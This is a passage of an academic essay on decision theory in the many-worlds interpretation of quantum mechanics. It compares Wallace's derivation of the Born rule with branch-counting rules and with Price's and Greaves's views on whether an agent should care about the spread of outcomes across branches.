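Savage's axioms show that a consistent agent bets according to some probabilities, but they allow it to give heads a probability of 99/100 even if it knows that the coin is fair. To exclude this, most philosophers add the Principal Principle, the principle that confidence should match known chance. Wallace says that in many-worlds we can prove the corresponding link between betting and weight rather than assume it. In the erasure argument, for example, an agent that knows the electron's two amplitudes are equal can't value a ticket on "up" more highly than the same ticket on "down", because after erasure the two bets end in the same physical state.

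No such argument is possible for a coin in a single world. If the coin lands heads, a bet on heads leaves the agent with £100 and a bet on tails leaves it with nothing, and destroying the record of the toss doesn't make those two situations the same. With branching, the final states can match only because each contains both results. This difference supports Wallace's view that Everett's interpretation is essential to the proof.

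The structure of the proof still gives some support to Brown and Ben Porath, who deny that the theorem justifies the Principal Principle. That principle tells a person how confident to be that something will happen, given its chance. Wallace's proof derives a formula for choice from a known quantum state and a set of axioms about preference. It doesn't give the agent a degree of confidence in "up", which the agent already knows will occur. To reach the Principal Principle, we would have to add the premises that weights are chances and that an agent's betting ratios measure its confidence even when it has no doubt about what will happen.

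The money agent needs neither addition, because a direct link from weight to choice is enough for it to rank A against B. Greaves's caring measure is such a link, and Papineau would have the agent stipulate one. Wallace derives the link from axioms that a critic can examine one at a time, so an agent that prefers to count its branches, or to judge an act only by its worst branch, has to say which axiom it rejects.

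## Weighing branches or counting them

An agent that rejects Wallace's theorem might prefer branch counting, in which all branches matter equally, regardless of weight. It would use the fraction of its branches that give a result wherever the Born rule would use weight. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) traces the idea to the physicist Bryce DeWitt, who popularized Everett's work in the 1970s, and says that critics discredited it before a recent revival.

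### Every successor counts once

If both results of a measurement occur, it is hard to see how one could matter less. A successor on a branch of weight 0.01 has a complete brain and life. In *Conquering Mount Everett*, Khawaja argues that pain on such a branch must hurt as much as pain on any other, because otherwise people could feel their world divide. He quotes Vaidman, who grants that a neutron with a tiny "measure of existence" moves exactly like one with measure 1. If weight decides how much successors matter, a rational agent must sometimes cause unbearable pain to millions of low-weight successors to benefit a few high-weight ones. Khawaja finds this very hard to accept.

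An agent that has ranked gambles may find weighing branches more familiar than counting them. Someone who crosses a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill accepts a tiny chance of a terrible injury. If many-worlds is true, some of that person's successors presumably do get hit, on branches of tiny total weight. Someone who weighs branches can still think the crossing reasonable, but someone who counts them has to ask how many of those branches there are.

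The bolder agent's utility is proportional to the money. If act B produces one branch for each result, counting branches gives B an average of (100 + 0)/2 = £50, which beats the £40 from A. But if a device on the £0 branch then makes a further measurement with three results that nobody cares about, there are three branches with nothing and one with £100, so B averages £25, less than A's £40. The cautious agent, for whom £40 has a utility of 0.6, rejects B in both cases. If the £100 branch splits three ways instead, B is worth 0.75 to the cautious agent, which then accepts it.

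These sums did not use the weights. As *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) points out, simple counting gives each result of a two-result measurement a probability of 0.5, whatever the amplitudes. An act that pays £100 on a result with weight 0.01 and nothing on the other is then worth £50, the same as B.

### No definite number of branches

Decoherence separates branches by making the interference between them very small, but it doesn't determine how small the interference must be. Khawaja recounts Wallace's example, which divides the possible positions of things into cells and treats each history through the cells as a branch. Smaller cells give more branches. If the cells are too small, interference between neighbouring histories returns, but there is no exact size at which this happens. Mandolesi adds that grouping similar branches might give a stable number,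 but that number would depend on how coarsely we grouped them. Greaves called equal concern for all one's successors incoherent for much the same reason.

Counting one branch per result is an idealization. Saunders (2022), in *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics*, points out that decoherence happens constantly at near-microscopic scales, and that even the faint radiation left over from the early universe can decohere a speck of dust. Any real measurement therefore produces an enormous number of branches for each result. If existence is what matters, we should count all of them, and the number for each result depends on how the device responds to that result. Suppose one device produces twice as many "up" branches as "down" branches, and another produces half as many. B is then worth about £67 on the first device and £33 on the second, though the electron and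 the payments are the same.

Saunders mainly objects that these numbers don't reflect the quantum state. If we reduce the weight of "up" from 0.5 to a billionth, the device still produces the same two sets of branches in the same ratio. The "up" branches vanish only when the weight is exactly zero, and no laboratory ever prepares such a state, because the angle between the device that prepares the electron and the device that measures it can vary continuously. The old rule therefore gives the same answer for every state anyone will ever measure.

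This causes trouble for A as well as B. Saunders notes that a particle confined to one region has, an instant later, some amplitude everywhere. An act that hands over £40 presumably leaves a tiny amplitude for branches where the money doesn't arrive, so no act gives exactly the same result on every branch. Under strict counting, there would be no definite outcomes to agree on. The agent could ignore branches below some tiny weight, but then it would be using weight to decide which successors matter.

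### Splits that nobody cares about

Wallace's other objection is that the fraction of branches with a given result can change after the measurement. Suppose a device measures an electron's spin and then measures a second electron only if the first result was "up". After the first measurement, one of the two branches has "up" for the first electron. After the second, two of the three branches do. The fraction has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, though nothing about the first result has changed.

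An agent whose estimates drift like this can lose money on every branch. Suppose the bolder agent buys a ticket for B at £49, just under the £50 it thinks B is worth, and closes its eyes during the measurement. The £0 branch then splits three ways. The agent still hasn't looked, but it now values the ticket at £25, so it sells for £26, leaving every successor £23 poorer. Sebens and Carroll have made this kind of criticism. The abstract of their joint paper, which Carroll (2014) includes in *Why Probability in Quantum Mechanics is Given by the Wave Function Squared*, calls it tempting but inadvisable to treat each branch as equally probable.

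The agent could avoid this loss by predicting the split and valuing B at £25 from the start. But each branch will keep splitting for as long as light and air interact with anything in it, so the agent would need to know the whole future of both branches to choose between A and B today.

The philosopher Peter Lewis distinguishes two ways of counting, averaging the successors' payoffs and adding them up, and each conflicts with a different axiom of Wallace's. A successor with £0 who averages doesn't mind splitting into three successors with £0, because the average is still £0. This satisfies branching indifference, the axiom that an agent doesn't mind a split that leaves every successor's reward unchanged. But the original agent does mind, because the split reduces B's average payoff from £50 to £25. The original agent therefore disagrees with its successor, which violates diachronic consistency.

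For an agent that adds up the amounts across its branches, B is worth £100 both before and after the split, so the original agent and its successors agree and its plans stay stable. But adding violates branching indifference, because a successor with £40 gains by splitting into three successors with £40 each, which add up to £120.

Adding also fails the minimum test for the translation. Three branches with £40 each add up to more than one branch with £100, so the agent could prefer £40 everywhere to £100 everywhere, which breaks agreement on definite outcomes. Sums also depend on the zero of the utility scale, which the old ranking leaves arbitrary. With utilities of 0, 40 and 100, and one branch per result, B's total of 100 beats an unsplit A's total of 40. If we subtract 100 from every utility, B's total becomes −100 and A's becomes −60, so A wins. The averages become −50 and −60, so B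 still wins if we average.

### Is branching indifference a demand of reason?

Both objections depend on later splitting being inconsequential, and someone who counts branches may deny that. Khawaja thinks principles like branching indifference get their appeal from the single-world case, where the details of a measurement obviously don't affect what anyone receives. In many worlds, those details affect how many successors receive each result. He also thinks Wallace's method is backwards, because an agent that knows what every successor will get can simply choose the best total and has no reason to obey an axiom that forbids that choice. In a second paper on Wallace's proof, Mandolesi examines Wallace's case for the axioms and concludes that they aren't reasonable enough to be requirements of rationality.

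Branching indifference alone doesn't imply the Born rule. An agent that judges each act by its worst branch satisfies the axiom, and so does an agent that averages over branches. Wallace also needs diachronic consistency to exclude the averaging agent. Branching indifference is a claim about value, that an extra successor with the same reward adds nothing. Someone who thinks that every additional happy life makes the world better can deny this without contradicting themselves.

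But the money agent has its own reason to accept branching indifference. In the old model, it would have paid nothing for a coin toss in another room that changed nobody's prize. If it ranked gambles by their overall probabilities, adding such a toss to a gamble did not change the gamble's rank. Branching indifference is the natural translation of that attitude, whether or not every rational agent must accept it.

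### Counting at the moment of looking

Khawaja accepts that the simple rule is inconsistent over time and considers two replacements. Local Branch-Counting, which he credits to Saunders, divides credence equally among the branches that each measurement creates, then multiplies credences across successive measurements. In the two-electron example, "down" gets 1/2 and the two "up" branches get 1/4 each, so the first result keeps its probability of 1/2. Saunders rejects this rule because it still ignores the amplitudes, and reports a 2019 result by Kelvin McQueen and Vaidman that it would allow faster-than-light signals.

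Khawaja's own rule, Indexed Branch-Counting, counts the branches that exist when the agent looks. The agent should give "up" a credence of 1/2 if it looks straight after the first measurement, or 2/3 if it keeps its eyes shut until after the second. Since the agent uses the count for one fixed time, its credence doesn't change, and it avoids the £23 loss.

His first argument for the rule is about accuracy. Suppose an agent has credence δ that it is on a £100 branch, and the penalty for error is the square of the distance from the truth. Each £100 successor then has a penalty of (1 − δ)², and each £0 successor has a penalty of δ². With one £100 branch and three £0 branches, a credence of 0.5 gives a total penalty of 1, while a credence of 0.25 gives the lowest possible total, 0.75. In general, the total is lowest when δ equals the fraction of branches with £100.

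That result depends on counting every branch's penalty equally. If we weight the penalties instead, £100 has a weight of 0.5, the rest of the four branches share the other 0.5, and the best credence in £100 is 0.5. Khawaja knows that an unweighted total may look question-begging. He defends it with the argument about pain, that nothing about a low-weight successor's experience makes its errors matter less.

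His second argument begins with a die. You would normally give a 3 a probability of 1/6, but if you learned that half of the next ten rolls would be 3s, you should give it 1/2 on the next roll. Khawaja thinks Everettians always have this kind of information, because they know how many successors will see each result. He then imagines the n observers distributed over the n branches in every possible order, and requires equal credence in orders that produce the same frequencies. This gives each branch a credence of 1/n. An Everettian can reply that there are no separate observers to distribute, since each successor is the person on its own branch. The die example also assumes that the rolls are alike in every way that matters to the bet, and people who weigh branches deny that branches are alike in this way.

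Indexed counting oddly implies that the money agent could improve any lottery ticket by arranging for a few meaningless measurements to be made if it wins. Suppose it holds a ticket that pays £100 on a weight of 0.01, and each result has one branch. Before the agent looks, a machine splits the winning branch into 99 branches and leaves the losing branch alone. The agent should now be 99% confident that it has won.

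A bet on money also has no obvious moment at which to count branches. Khawaja suggests counting them when the agent receives and uses up the payoff. If the payoff is accuracy, that happens when the agent looks at the outcome. But an agent may spend £100 over several months, while the branches keep multiplying.

Khawaja compares the lack of an exact branch count to vagueness in chances. The chances in statistical mechanics may be vague because they depend on an imprecise law about the low entropy of the early universe, yet people still use them. An agent could adopt a range of credences, or could accept a claim about what it should believe only if the claim is true on every reasonable way of drawing the branches. Khawaja argues that the ratios of branch counts don't match the weights on any reasonable way of drawing them, so the Born rule is wrong in general even though no exact alternative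 is right.

This answers the charge that counting is meaningless, but it doesn't help much with a decision. If reasonable ways of drawing the branches give between one and three £0 branches for every £100 branch, B is worth between £25 and £50, and the bolder agent can't tell whether it is worth more than £40. Khawaja doesn't estimate how wide the real range would be.

Dizadji-Bahmani (2018), in *In Defence of Branch Counting in an Everettian Multiverse*, emphasizes that the decision-theoretic and self-location approaches must show that an agent facing branching is required to set its credences in a particular way. Khawaja cites Dizadji-Bahmani's 2015 paper among those that doubt branching indifference. If that axiom is optional, branch counting may be permissible even if nobody has shown that it is correct.

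### Branches of equal size

Saunders agrees with the critics that the old rule fails, but thinks it odd for a theory of many worlds to have no use for the number of worlds. His remedy borrows from Ludwig Boltzmann, who in 1877 wanted to count the microscopic states of a gas. There are infinitely many, so Boltzmann divided the space of possible states into cells of equal volume and counted the cells. Changing the size of the cells changes the counts but, apart from rounding, not the ratio between them.

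Saunders divides the quantum state into branches of equal amplitude. Suppose "up" has weight 0.7, "down" has weight 0.3, and each branch has weight 0.001. The branches don't interfere, so their weights add, and there must be 700 "up" branches and 300 "down" branches. With branches of weight 0.0001, the numbers are 7,000 and 3,000. Either way, an agent that counts the branches equally gives "up" a credence of 0.7, as the Born rule does.

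Later splitting no longer changes the answer. In act B, the £100 branch and the £0 branch contain 500 pieces each. When the £0 branch splits three ways, its 500 pieces fall into three groups, and B is still worth £50. Saunders reads branching indifference as the claim that an agent doesn't mind how its pieces are grouped as long as they all carry the same reward. He thinks someone who counts branches should find this especially easy to accept.

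An obvious objection to Saunders's rule is that it assumes the answer by requiring equal amplitudes. He concedes there is something to this, but replies that amplitude, unlike the number of four-leaf clovers on a branch, determines the structure of the quantum state. He relies on Deutsch's symmetry argument for the further claim that equal pieces deserve equal credence, and he says Wallace's axioms are still needed to show what an agent ought to do. His rule therefore doesn't give the money agent a new reason to follow the weights, but he thinks it explains the statistics we observe, since they are the statistics on the great majority of branches.

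Khawaja objects that branches were supposed to be whatever decoherence separates, and decoherence doesn't separate the state into equal pieces. He also doubts that the old rule's sudden jumps are a defect. A function that is 1 if a system has an exactly definite energy and 0 otherwise also jumps, and there is nothing physically wrong with it. Saunders made a stronger argument in *The Everett Interpretation* (2021). Everettians derive separate worlds by neglecting parts of the state with very low amplitude, and someone who counts every branch equally isn't entitled to neglect them. Khawaja answers that the dynamics are the same whatever rule we use for credences. That is true, but it doesn't explain why an agent that ignores weight may leave those parts out of its count.

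*Many Retrocausal Worlds* objects that Saunders's rule follows neither from his view of probability as frequency nor from the postulates of quantum mechanics, and gives branches a "thickness" instead. Vaidman says he doesn't see how branch counting could solve the problem. Saunders develops the idea further in *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability* (2024), which treats the quantum state as a finite number of decohering microstates, all of which exist, and takes probability to be frequency among them. In a further paper, he starts from four postulates about physical probability, one of them close to a ban on action at a distance.

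In *Many Discrete Worlds*, McKenzie proposes that worlds never split and that each consists of an immense number of identical copies, proportional to its weight. Counting copies then gives the Born rule directly, but the copies are an extra assumption about what exists.

### When branches multiply

The choice between adding and averaging matters most when we compare different times. *Ethics in Many Worlds* describes a case in which each world becomes ten worlds every day, and someone can visit a spa for five hours today or two hours in ten days. Without branching, the longer visit is better. But in ten days there will be ten billion copies of the visitor, so if we add their hours, the later visit is better because it totals 20 billion hours. By the same reasoning, an hour at the dentist today is better than half an hour in ten days, which would total five billion hours of discomfort.

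*Ethics in Many Worlds* considers someone choosing for another person, to avoid puzzles about which copy is oneself. If total welfare matters and each branch counts once, later events far outweigh earlier ones because they happen in more branches, and real branching is far faster than tenfold a day. Even someone who gave many-worlds a probability of one in a million would expect 20,000 hours from the later spa visit, compared with five from the earlier one.

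Averaging avoids this because adding copies doesn't change the average, but according to the essay, average utilitarianism has strange implications of its own. A philosopher of physics consulted for the essay thought the argument probably depended on being able to count branches. If total weight stays constant, tomorrow's ten branches together have the same weight as today's one branch, and the visitor should choose five hours over two.

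The essay's writer finds this hard to accept as a claim about experience. If every wire and component of a conscious machine were split lengthwise to make two machines that perform the same computation, it would be odd to say that each machine matters half as much, or that both minds were present in the original. When a commenter agreed that low-weight branches are "less real", the writer asked whether today's welfare then matters far less than yesterday's, since today's branch is so much smaller. The commenter answered that weight is a generalization of counting that replaces the number of people in a utilitarian sum, and isn't a property of an experience. That answer works for the spa, because the total for each day is the same, but it doesn't explain why this should be the right way to count.

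### Duplicates

Some people hold that an exact copy of an experience adds nothing. A forum post, *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, calls this the Ignore-Copies view. The argument for it is that an experience has no definite number of physical copies, so the number can't matter. This closely resembles the objection that there is no definite number of branches. According to the post, the view seriously undermines some of the most appealing derivations of the Born rule.

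McKenzie's proposal shows why. Under it, a weight of 0.7 for "up" could mean 700 identical copies of the "up" world and 300 of the "down" world. If duplicates count as one, there is only one "up" experience and one "down" experience, so the odds are even again, as under the simplest counting rule. Saunders's pieces differ only in microscopic ways that nobody could feel, so they face the same problem if branches that feel the same count as duplicates.

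The Ignore-Copies view is less of a problem for Deutsch's derivation. He also divides a heavier branch into equal parts, but he attaches a different side payment to each, so the successors have different experiences. Wallace's proof doesn't count copies, and someone who ignores duplicates can easily accept branching indifference. The Ignore-Copies view rules out only the explanation that heavier branches matter more because they contain more copies. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* says that intuitions about identical copies don't fully extend to quantum branches and that there seems to be no theory of why.

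### Which old preferences would change

The table gives the value of two bets to the bolder agent under each rule.

| Rule | B, one branch per result | B, after the £0 branch splits three ways | £100 on weight 0.01, one branch per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Born rule) | £50 | £50 | £1 |
| Average over branches | £50 | £25 | £50 |
| Sum over branches | £100 | £100 | £100 |
| Local Branch-Counting | £50 | £50 | £50 |
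| Indexed Branch-Counting | £50 | £50 or £25, depending on when the agent looks | £50 |
| Equal-amplitude counting | £50 | £50 | £1 |

Apart from rounding, equal-amplitude counting changes none of the agent's old preferences, but the other counting rules change many. Suppose an act pays £100 on some weight and nothing on the rest, and each result has one branch. The bolder agent used to prefer such an act to a sure £40 when the chance of £100 was above 0.4. If it averages over branches, it prefers the act at any weight above zero, so its preference reverses for weights between 0 and 0.4. The cautious agent used to require a chance above 0.6. If it averages over branches, it always refuses, so its preference reverses for weights between 0.6 and 1. Each agent's preference reverses for two fifths of the possible weights.

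Assuming more realistic numbers of branches doesn't solve the problem. If a device always produces the same ratio of "up" branches to "down" branches, an agent that averages over branches will either accept every bet of this kind on that device or refuse them all, whatever the branches' weights. It will also keep revising its choices, because the branches never stop splitting.

An agent that had ranked only the three sums of money has no preferences over gambles to lose. Averaging the branches equally is consistent with that ranking, as long as we ignore the stray branches of tiny weight. To reject averaging, the agent needs some other preference, such as the preference for smoothness that rules out the best-branch rule. Averaging violates smoothness because a tiny change in weight can change an act's value a lot. With one branch per result, an act that pays nothing everywhere is worth £0,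 and moving a billionth of the weight to £100 raises its value to £50.

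## Deciding whether the spread across branches matters in itself

Weighing branches and counting them both add up what happens on each branch separately. An agent might also care about how the results are distributed. It might dislike B because one successor gets £100 while another gets nothing, and changing the branches' weights in the sum wouldn't account for that inequality.

### Something new to have preferences about

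The fullest case for such an agent comes from Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. He argues that decision theory puts no limit on what an agent may care about, except that it must be real. If a gamble has only one real result, the agent can care only about that result and be unsure what it will be. In many worlds all the results are real, so the whole pattern of results is real too, and the agent can have preferences about it.

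This matters for the Deutsch–Wallace argument because the Born rule is a ranking of whole quantum states. An agent that knows the state each act will produce has no uncertainty left, so maximizing expected utility with the branch weights amounts to ranking those states. Suppose another agent ranks states differently, perhaps by putting any state with no badly-off successors above every state that has some. It is rational for this agent to act on its preferences, and it could follow the Born rule only by acting against them. Price concludes that the Deutsch–Wallace argument can't rest on rationality alone. He adds that Wallace can't easily dismiss preferences about whole states, since Wallace himself requires agents to be indifferent between acts that produce the same whole state.

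Greaves had already considered agents of this kind. She accepts that any ranking of whole states can be self-consistent, but compares it to an arbitrary ranking of gambles in the old model, such as one that puts a 0.3 chance of a prize above both a 0.2 chance and a 0.4 chance. That ranking is also consistent, but we reject it because the axioms it breaks seem sensible and lead to sensible choices.

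Price thinks that caring about the spread across branches is not comparable to its nearest equivalent in the old model, caring about probabilities for their own sake, for two reasons. First, the branches are the core of the physical theory, whereas nobody has to believe in probabilities as extra ingredients of the world. Second, the branches contain more of what people already care about, such as people who are happy or in pain. A high chance of a prize does nobody any good if the prize never arrives, whereas the pain of a person's successor in a branch is real.

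### The shark victim and the seven children

Price imagines that a shark bites off his right leg. A hospital offers to replace it with a mirror-image copy of his left leg. Accepting seems rational, despite a small risk that he will lose the other leg or die under the anaesthetic. He then learns that the hospital copies whole bodies. The surgeons will make a second Price, remove that copy's right leg and give it to the first. The copy will wake up legless in another ward, and when he complains, the staff will show him the consent form on which "he" accepted the risk.

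Price is much less happy to gain a leg this way than to gain it at some risk to himself. Being certain that he will be the one with two legs doesn't make him happier about it, and neither does learning that the other ward is on a branch with very low weight. He accepts that a better understanding of probability might remove these intuitions, but he thinks Everettians need to argue for that.

The case resembles a familiar objection to utilitarianism. If only the total matters, small gains to many people can always outweigh a terrible loss to one. But most people would refuse to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway tram, even if his death would save several passengers. Price suggests that an Everettian might likewise refuse to let any successor fall below some baseline for the sake of modest gains to others. The Everettian might also mind unequal good luck less than unequal bad luck, and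 buy lottery tickets so that one successor is certain to win the jackpot while the others lose only the price of a ticket. So Price's agent isn't simply cautious. Price offers these principles as illustrations, not as a complete theory.

His other main example is a will. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will makes six children better off and nobody worse off, yet Price says many of us would think it worse because it is unjust. An agent that judged branches the same way would prefer £40 on every branch to an act that gives £100 on 6/7 of the weight and £40 on the rest. It would then have to accept that moving weight from a worse outcome to a better one can make an act worse.

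The will may be a poor guide to branches, however. The seventh child will probably find out about the other six and may feel that the parent loved them more, whereas successors on different branches never meet and nobody has slighted any of them. A forum thread about a podcast discussion between Carroll and the philosopher Lara Buchak, *inequality penalty morality in many worlds*, compares a gamble with making 100 copies of a person, of whom one gets $20 million, one gets nothing and 98 get $1 million each. A commenter could see why inequality matters when people envy one another or share resources, but not why it should matter between groups that can never observe each other. The post's writer replied that it would matter to anyone who cares about inequality in general and believes that unreachable people are as real as everyone else.

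### Why a small chance excuses neglect

Before the ordinary leg operation, Price gives little thought to the version of himself who loses both legs. He explains that he is very confident this person will never exist, and that nobody has a duty of care to someone who doesn't exist. According to Price's Credence–Existence Link, a probability measures our confidence that something will be real, and a low enough probability amounts in practice to believing that it won't be. If the unlucky patient does turn out to exist, Price may be to blame for his overconfidence, but not for acting on it.

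An Everettian can't discount a low-weight, unlucky successor on the grounds that he probably won't exist, because she is certain that he will. Price says Greaves needs a measure that affects decisions as confidence in someone's non-existence does, but is compatible with certainty that he will exist. Greaves suggests that a low-weight successor is fully real but that there is "less of" him. Price can't see why his concern for someone should depend on how much of that person there is. A rule against deliberate harm is no weaker when the harm is rare, so he doubts that it should be weaker when there is less of the victim.

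*One world versus many* (2009) makes the same point with an imaginary multiverse run by simulators. Whenever someone pushes a button, the simulators create new universes and write a number inconspicuously in each one. The number of new universes with a given outcome varies, but the numbers written in them always add up to the same constant. The inhabitants would like to give every universe equal importance, but can't because they don't know how many there will be. They can consistently use the written numbers as measures of importance instead. If they want an outcome's importance not to depend on how many universes contain it, they have no other way to assign importance to individual universes. But the numbers are only bookkeeping, so the lack of an alternative gives the inhabitants no reason to care less about people in universes with small numbers.

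An Everettian can reply that branch weights are part of the physics. Greaves notes that amplitudes, unlike the simulators' numbers, govern interference. This shows that weight is physically real, but it doesn't explain why weight should determine how much a successor's pain matters, because interference between decohered branches is negligible.

The philosopher Alastair Wilson claims that Everettians may treat each branch as a separate possible world, so that only one's own branch is actual. This would restore Price's excuse, because an agent could ignore the other branches as mere possibilities. *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* objects that these branches share a past with ours and are still physically real, so we lack the justification for ignoring them that we have for ignoring merely possible worlds.

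### Refusing to compare branches numerically

Greaves argues that there is no realistic alternative to caring about branches in proportion to their weight. Price replies that this could mean either that no other measure would work for an agent that maximizes expected utility, or that no agent could sensibly do anything other than maximize expected utility. The failure of branch counting supports only the first claim.

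Price challenges the second claim by describing a view he calls Outcome Egalitarianism. On this view, every outcome that occurs has the same kind of claim on the agent's attention, and nothing makes one outcome count for more than another, including its weight or the number of branches that contain it. The view doesn't depend on counting branches, so the objection that they have no definite number doesn't affect it.

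But it is hard to see how an agent could use the view. After B, someone has £100 and someone has nothing. Both have a claim, and the view has no rule for settling between them. Like strict branch counting, it also has trouble with stray branches of tiny weight. If all three sums occur somewhere after every act, an agent that ignores weight can't even prefer an act that nominally gives £100 on every branch to one that nominally gives £0 on every branch.

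*Set Theory and Many Worlds* (2023) identifies weight with objective probability, and therefore disregards the bizarre results on these branches, such as a smartphone turning into a likeness of a salamander. It still accepts that their existence might raise the kind of moral problems Price describes.

Price admits that his suggestions fall well short of a unified policy and do little to prevent what he calls nihilism, the view that nothing rationally constrains an Everettian's preferences about whole states.

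### Are the successors all one person?

Greaves answered the comparison with justice in a panel discussion in 2007. Ordinary uncertainty involves one recipient, while branching and the division of goods among people involve many. But under both uncertainty and branching, every recipient is the agent, which isn't true when goods are divided among different people. Greaves thinks this second difference is the important one, and that expected utility should therefore apply to branching as it does to uncertainty.

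Her view has some support in ordinary life. People accept a painful operation now for better health later, but they would not force the operation on a stranger to make someone else healthier. In Greaves's example of branching, she can sign a form that will get one successor force-fed olives, which she hates, and another given chocolate. She treats the choice as weighing the interests of her own future selves, and a person may make sacrifices for herself that she couldn't impose on others.

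Price replies that decision theory covers only what the agent cares about when choosing, and that can include anybody. Suppose a dying man wants to maximize the total happiness of a group of children, and then learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them. If he will still care about the whole group after he is reincarnated, his plans stay the same. If he will then care only about the child he becomes, the news still gives him no reason to abandon the others, because he already knew that there would be a child with that outlook. He might decide to favour his future self, but rationality doesn't require it.

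This shows that the successors' identity can't force an agent to treat branching like a gamble, but not that an agent would be wrong to do so. If Alice cared about gambles only because of what would happen to her, she has good reason to trade her successors' interests against one another, because they all continue her life. Her will is harder to classify because none of the people who may inherit is Alice, but all of them are her daughter. Greaves's test would be more plausible if it asked whether the recipients are all the same person, whoever that is.

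Wallace allows that it might be callous, but not irrational, to make a copy of yourself, send it to do a dangerous job and take steps to stop it from shirking. He would presumably say the same of the shark victim. He thinks branching is different because it never stops, which is why he requires diachronic consistency.

### Wallace's list of rival rules

At the end of his formal paper, Wallace goes through proposed alternatives to the Born rule and says what is wrong with each. The table leaves out branch counting.

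| Rule | What the agent does | Wallace's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Fatness | Multiplies the weight of each branch by the agent's mass there | Breaks diachronic consistency |
| Fake state | Takes the weights from a quantum state other than the real one | Breaks state supervenience |
| Distributive justice | Won't let one successor suffer for the advantage of others | Breaks continuity if the ban is absolute; otherwise a change of utilities gives similar choices |
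| Variety | Prefers physics to history, but prefers to study each on half the branches | Breaks diachronic consistency, unless "history chosen by the process" is a separate reward |
| Anything goes | Accepts any transitive ranking of acts | Ignores diachronic consistency, state supervenience and the limits on what an agent can carry out |
| Curl up and die | Denies that any strategy is rational | The Born rule is available, and nothing is wrong with it |
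| Contextual | Lets the probability of a result depend on what else the device measures | Breaks state supervenience |

The distributive-justice rule is Price's. Wallace replies that an Everettian who is moved by the successors' suffering can give bad outcomes a lower utility and good ones less extra utility. Suppose the bolder agent, for whom £40 has a utility of 0.4, lowers the utility of £0 from 0 to −0.5 once it accepts that someone really will be left with nothing. B's value falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the agent now chooses A while still following the Born rule. Wallace isn't inclined to make such changes himself, and says readers may call him callous for this.

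Some agents might prefer one reward to another, but take the lesser reward if the greater one came with any weight, however small, on a dire punishment. This violates continuity. Wallace considers continuity close to unassailable, but Mandolesi is less sure, because small disturbances in many worlds can create completely different new worlds. Wallace notes that his proof uses continuity mainly to exclude infinite utilities, and that a more complicated version could include them. But if every act leaves some tiny weight on the punishment, an agent that gave it infinite disutility would have to minimize that weight before considering anything else.

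A change of utilities doesn't deal with Price's seven children. As long as £100 has a higher utility than £40, expected utility will favour £100 on 6/7 of the weight and £40 on the rest over £40 everywhere. An agent that wants to avoid inequality itself has to value the pattern. *One world versus many* gives a general formula for this:

∑ f₁(Uᵢ)pᵢ + ∑ f₂(Uᵢ, Uⱼ)pᵢpⱼ + …

Here Uᵢ is the utility on branch i and pᵢ is its weight. The first sum adds up the value of each branch taken separately, and the second adds up the value of pairs of branches. In a simple example, f₁ is the utility itself and f₂ is −k times the gap between the two utilities. An act's value is then its expected utility minus k times the average gap between branches. B has an expected utility of 0.5 and an average gap of 0.5. If k is 0.3, the bolder agent values B at 0.35 and A at 0.4, so it chooses A.

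This agent can disagree with its successors. Suppose an act gives £100 on half the weight and lets the successors on the other half choose between A and B. If those successors consider only their own half, they choose A, because it is worth 0.4 and B is worth 0.35. But the original agent wants them to choose B, because the whole pattern is then worth about 0.64, compared with 0.61 if they choose A. This disagreement violates diachronic consistency. The successors could agree with the original agent by also considering the half that already has £100, but their preferences would then depend on more than the state of their own branch, which violates state supervenience.

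As Price complains, Wallace's axioms assume that each successor cares only about what happens from its own branch onwards. The assumption has a practical justification, because branches that separated from ours years ago still exist, and a successor that cared about the whole pattern across branches would have to take them all into account.

The example also shows what an agent would have to accept to follow the seven children literally. With this formula, an agent prefers the equal will only if k is more than 3.5, and such an agent would rather have £0 on every branch than £100 on 80% of the weight and £0 on the rest. An agent with k at 0.5 or less never objects to moving weight to a better outcome.

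### Other ways to rank the pattern

*One world versus many* describes several more agents of this kind. The "future self elitist" looks only at the best-off successor. The "median utilitarian" ranks the successors from worst off to best off and looks at the one halfway along, by weight. The "future self democrat" imagines the successors voting on the available bets, with votes counted by weight. Each of these agents violates at least one of Greaves and Myrvold's axioms for branching. The elitist violates a continuity axiom, the median utilitarian violates an axiom similar to Independence, and the democrat's preferences can be intransitive.

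According to *One world versus many*, it is dogmatic to call these agents irrational. Each has a clear rule and an intelligible motive. The elitist's rule would look foolish in a single world, where the best possible future probably won't happen, but in many worlds the agent knows that its best successor will be real. On this view, the axioms express a preference for averaging, which is only one reasonable attitude to a group of successors. The argument works less well for the democrat, because an agent with circular preferences will have trouble choosing anything.

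The agent that has ranked only the three sums of money can use the median rule, which doesn't require numerical utilities. Under this rule the agent chooses A over B, and would give up A as soon as the weight on £100 exceeded 0.5. But the agent's old ranking gives it no reason to choose the median over, for example, the successor a quarter of the way up, and a tiny change in weight can reverse the choice.

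Another common defense of axioms uses arguments like the money pump, which rely on a certain loss. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) argues that no loss is certain in many worlds, because on some branches the opponent spontaneously fails to collect. More generally, some successors will do well however badly their predecessors chose. This is a fair objection to the word "certain", but in a single world there is also a tiny chance that the opponent will fail to collect, and almost nobody would accept the bets for that reason. The objection has practical force only for an agent that already refuses to discount low-weight branches.

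### Whether value belongs to single branches

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reached a conclusion similar to Price's in a 2009 blog post, *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*. He traces the problem to Savage, who separated the states of the world from the consequences an agent values. This encourages people to think of consequences as simple events, such as receiving $100. But as the mathematician Robert Aumann pointed out to Savage, the value of $100 may depend on whether your wife survives a dangerous operation. Schwarz thinks people value entire histories, including things that happen long after they die.

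He has two objections to the Deutsch–Wallace argument. The first is that an agent chooses a physical process, and may care about more than the money it pays out. The process might also produce a lot of carbon dioxide or kill the agent's family. The second is that the value of a bet today depends on what the agent wants now, and is not simply an average of what the payoffs will be worth to the people who receive them. The agent might want money to go to branches of low weight, or care about branches where it doesn't exist.

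A commenter on the post answers the first objection by counting everything that happens after the bet as part of the payoff, so that "£100 and a lot of carbon dioxide" is a different payoff from "£100". This seems right for lasting effects, but it doesn't cover events that leave no trace. The commenter accepts that Wallace would treat a game in which your family dies, then returns to perfect health with no memory of it, as equal to one in which nothing happened to them.

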